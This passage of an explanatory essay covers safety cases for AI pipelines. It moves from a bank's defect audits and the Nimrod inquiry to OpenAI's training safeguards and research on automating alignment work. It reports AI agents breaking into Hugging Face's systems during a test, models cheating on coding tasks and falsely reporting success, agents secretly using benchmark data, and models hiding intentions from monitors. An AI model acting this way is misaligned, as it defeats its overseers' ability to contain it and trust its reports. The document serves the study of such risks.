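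The team therefore also checks 500 randomly chosen approved reports against their filings and finds that 14 (2.8%) are defective, with a 95% upper limit of 4.3%. This audit covers defects that nobody listed, provided the auditors recognise them. If the auditors find fewer than about 87% of the defective reports, the upper limit would exceed 5% once corrected for those they miss. The team can test the auditors by mixing in reports with planted defects. If they find 95 of 100, their detection rate is very probably above 87%.

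Once the pipeline is in use, the auditors check 60 random approved reports a month. Five or more defective reports trigger an alarm. At a true defect rate of 2.9%, chance alone would trigger an alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate rose to 10%, the chance of an alarm would be 73% in the first month and 93% within two months. The team also tracks how often each stage check flags something. A drop could mean that the stage has improved or that the check has stopped working, so the team keeps planting a few defects to tell which.

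Finally, the bank decides which findings would withdraw its approval.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Five or more defective reports in a monthly audit | Stop using new reports until the team has found the cause |
| A new model version, prompt or data source | Repeat the affected measurements before using it |
| A retest in which a stage check catches clearly less than 70% of planted defects | Recalculate the remaining rate and suspend approval if it could exceed 5% |
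| A serious defect of a kind missing from the list | Search past reports for it and measure whether any check catches it |
| Reports on banks or other companies outside the stated use | Withhold approval until the team has tested such reports |
| An error in data that the pipeline and the auditors share | Discard the audit and repeat it with the original filings |

The bank should decide on these responses before release, because afterwards a team with a deadline can find an innocent explanation for almost any single bad result. Perkin-Elmer's staff did this when two instruments contradicted their test of the Hubble mirror.

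### When a safety case becomes paperwork

A case can contain all these parts and still be worthless. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The original manufacturers had been paid several hundred thousand pounds to prepare a safety case, which concluded that the aircraft was safe.

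Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, whose report, the Nimrod Review, appeared in 2009. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that the crews and engineers at the aircraft's base had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation. About 40% of the risks in it were still open or lacked proper precautions, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel could reach very hot pipes.

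According to passages of the Review in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because conditions had changed since the early years. The aircraft were ageing, maintenance problems were growing and the air force was flying them more heavily. Fuel leaks had also occurred in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to regard them as normal.

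Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Many were so long that the main dangers were hard to find among the trivial ones. The consultants who wrote them had sometimes never seen the aircraft, and auditors checked that the consultants had followed the procedure without judging the quality of the argument. He also warns about Goal Structuring Notation, which diagrams an argument by linking each claim to its support. The diagram starts from the goal of showing that the system is safe, which can tempt the people drawing it to look only for supporting evidence. Some diagrams he saw were yards long, and he thinks their complexity gave false comfort.

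Haddon-Cave recommended calling safety cases "risk cases", to remind authors that their job is to manage risk, not to assume safety. The British government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected this one, according to a presentation by the country's military aviation regulator, UK MAA (2014). Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls invaluable when people use them properly, but to make them shorter and have operators help write them.

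The bank could apply this advice with little effort. The engineers who run the pipeline and the loan officers who read its reports should write the case, and someone with no stake in the release should try to refute it. If writing the case changes nothing, it may be mere paperwork. At the bank, measuring the overlap raised the estimated defect rate from 1.7% to 2.9% and led the team to add an audit.

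### What carries over from older industries

Three practices from the older industries carry over to AI pipelines with little change. One is to control each step, as drug manufacturers do. Another is to use protection layers that do not share a cause of failure. The third is to require more evidence where a failure would be more severe, as aviation does with its five severity levels. A pipeline that drafts internal summaries might need a test with a few dozen planted defects and an occasional audit. One that can move money needs far larger tests, checks by people outside the team and a layer that can stop a payment even when it has passed every check.

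Other parts of the older methods depend on the process staying the same, and AI pipelines often change. A validated sterilisation cycle kills bacteria next year at the same rate as this year. A company that builds on another company's language model may face a new version within months, and its measurements may not hold for that version. The company can stay on the old version while the supplier offers it, or automate its tests with planted defects and rerun them at each change. Audits against original sources are harder to automate, so repeating them after frequent changes is expensive.

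Failure rates also depend on the input. A valve in a chemical plant does roughly the same job each time, so engineers can reuse its failure rate in many calculations. A language model that copies figures correctly from one layout of accounts may misread another, and models that keep short documents intact can introduce errors into long ones. The assurance case therefore has to specify the mix of inputs used to measure each failure rate.

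The hardest difference to address is that a pipeline may adapt to its checks when developers tune it for approval. In the older industries, people sometimes adapt to checks, as the Peanut Corporation of America's false *Salmonella* certificates show, but the physical processes do not; bacteria, for example, do not learn which bottles the laboratory will test. Developers can partly address this by keeping at least one check out of the tuning. If they change the pipeline after each audit until it passes, the audit becomes part of the tuning too, so they need new cases and sometimes a new kind of check.

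### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case usually supports a decision to put a system into use, but AI models can cause harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. On September 28, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training with a reward) on a frontier model. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star." OpenAI acknowledges that such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

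The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the later use of a model. Developers would review the training data and penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests. They would attack their own sandboxes (the closed environments where models run) to find gaps, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. A monitoring system would alert a person on call and pause a run before it caused harm.

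Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI recommends keeping this reasoning from the automated graders used in training, because rewarding harmless-looking reasoning could teach a model to hide its intentions. This does not completely remove the pressure on models to hide them. If developers dropped every run in which a monitor found bad intentions, they would still favour models whose intentions the monitor could not find.

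The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), welcomes the guidelines, which also call for written dissents, approval by senior leaders and a list of remaining risks. He thinks that even following all of them would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about the reliance on lists. The Nimrod safety case supports a related worry, because it listed many risks but left the fatal one unaddressed. A list of good practices also needs an argument showing how the practices together keep the risk below a stated level.

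By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of containment. It relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave. Alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend) matters more as the model gains broader access.

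Four outside organisations have also begun to assess OpenAI's models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), lists its four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
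- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend partly on the fourth. If a model could plan subversion without leaving a trace in its reasoning, finding no attempts would be much weaker evidence that there had been none. Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but it may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

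### Safety assessments built from AI-run research

AI agents may soon carry out much of the research that goes into these cases. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of agents helps to study whether the next one is safe to deploy. This research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden aim. If the probability is high enough, developers deploy that agent and use it to assess its own successor. In this long pipeline, an early error could affect every later decision.

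Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment even if none of the agents tries to sabotage it. Researchers cannot safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. They must then judge how much evidence the results provide about the real question. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" because they have no clear standard for a right answer and people get them wrong in systematic ways.

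Human research has the same problem. They give five reasons why errors in AI research would be harder to find:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that people tend to miss.
- Agents make mistakes that a human researcher would not. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would tell the model under study that it was being tested.
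- Agents that share parameters, training data and training methods are likely to make related errors.
- Agents can produce so much research that connections between the results become hard to see. Reviewers may also have less time for each one.
- Some arguments may rest on concepts that people cannot follow at all.

In many fields, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Physicists once thought light needed a medium to travel through, but they gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. But a wrong safety assessment might go unnoticed until developers have deployed a dangerous model.

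Bowkis and colleagues offer a warning without comparing how often reviewers find errors in human and AI research. They cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that people can currently catch many such errors fairly easily. Their first and third reasons have the best support from other work, since tuning for approval can make reviewers catch fewer errors, and language models share errors. Their claim about arguments beyond human understanding concerns future systems, and current evidence cannot settle it.

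### Ten results that agree

Even if every study is sound, an assessor can combine them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading.

Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that a model is safe. A safe model always passes each of ten tests, and an unsafe model passes each one half the time. If the tests are independent, an unsafe model has a 1 in 1,024 (1/2¹⁰) chance of passing all ten, so ten passes raise the odds that the model is safe to 1,024 to 1.

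Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten tests is false, in which case every model passes them, safe or not. An unsafe model then passes all ten with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.101.

A safe model still always passes, so the odds that the model is safe fall to 1/0.101, or about 10 to 1. The chance that it is unsafe is about 9%, not 0.1%.

| Number of passed tests | Odds of "safe" if the assumption is certain | 1% chance that it is false | 10% chance that it is false |
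|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 24 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 91 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

Ten more tests of the same kind would add almost nothing, just as extra checks stop helping once most misses share a cause. One more two-to-one result that did not rely on the assumption would double the odds to about 20 to 1. Evidence that cut the doubt about the assumption from 10% to 1% would raise them to 91 to 1.

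The assessor has to know that the tests share the assumption. Some links are easy to spot, such as two papers that use the same technique, but Bowkis and colleagues note that others may be unknown. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once. An agent could select a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, but the assessor would then have to trust that selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that Bayesian networks might help, since they represent the links between pieces of evidence explicitly, though a network can include only the links that someone has thought of.

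### Replies from more hopeful researchers

One response is to automate only research whose results people can score with benchmarks chosen in advance. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that reduce ten known problems, including sycophancy and deception, in small open models. The agents proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

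The design includes several of the protections a good pipeline needs. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing the result, so it could not invent a justification afterwards. A monitor compared the paper with the code. A separate program did the scoring, and the agents had no access to one benchmark for each problem. The agents' highest-ranked method beat the original model on all ten of these hidden benchmarks.

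Some agents still tried to cheat. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and others secretly used benchmark data. The true share may be higher, because the monitor that approved the code was also Claude Opus 4.8 and may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

Chen and colleagues accept the argument of Bowkis and colleagues, so they limit their own claim. They say automation may soon be practical for well-understood problems, which they contrast with tasks where success depends on open-ended human judgement. Their benchmarks are also only proxies for what developers care about. A model that scores better on tests of deception may still deceive in a situation unlike any of the tests, and someone has to judge how likely that is.

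In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about empirical research in general. He thinks people can check experiments more easily than conceptual work, such as deciding what a safety argument should look like. Progress on experiments could also help researchers learn how training carries over to new situations and how to evaluate harder work.

Bowkis and colleagues reply in effect that experiments involve more judgement than they seem to. An agent that tests a model for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to read an ambiguous result. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether agents that do well on work people can check will also do well on work people cannot check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this on research projects that finished after a model's training data ended.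 An agent would receive the early notes and code and continue the work, and researchers could compare its conclusions with the known results. They also suggest tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, to measure whether a method of supervision helps the non-experts reach the right verdict.
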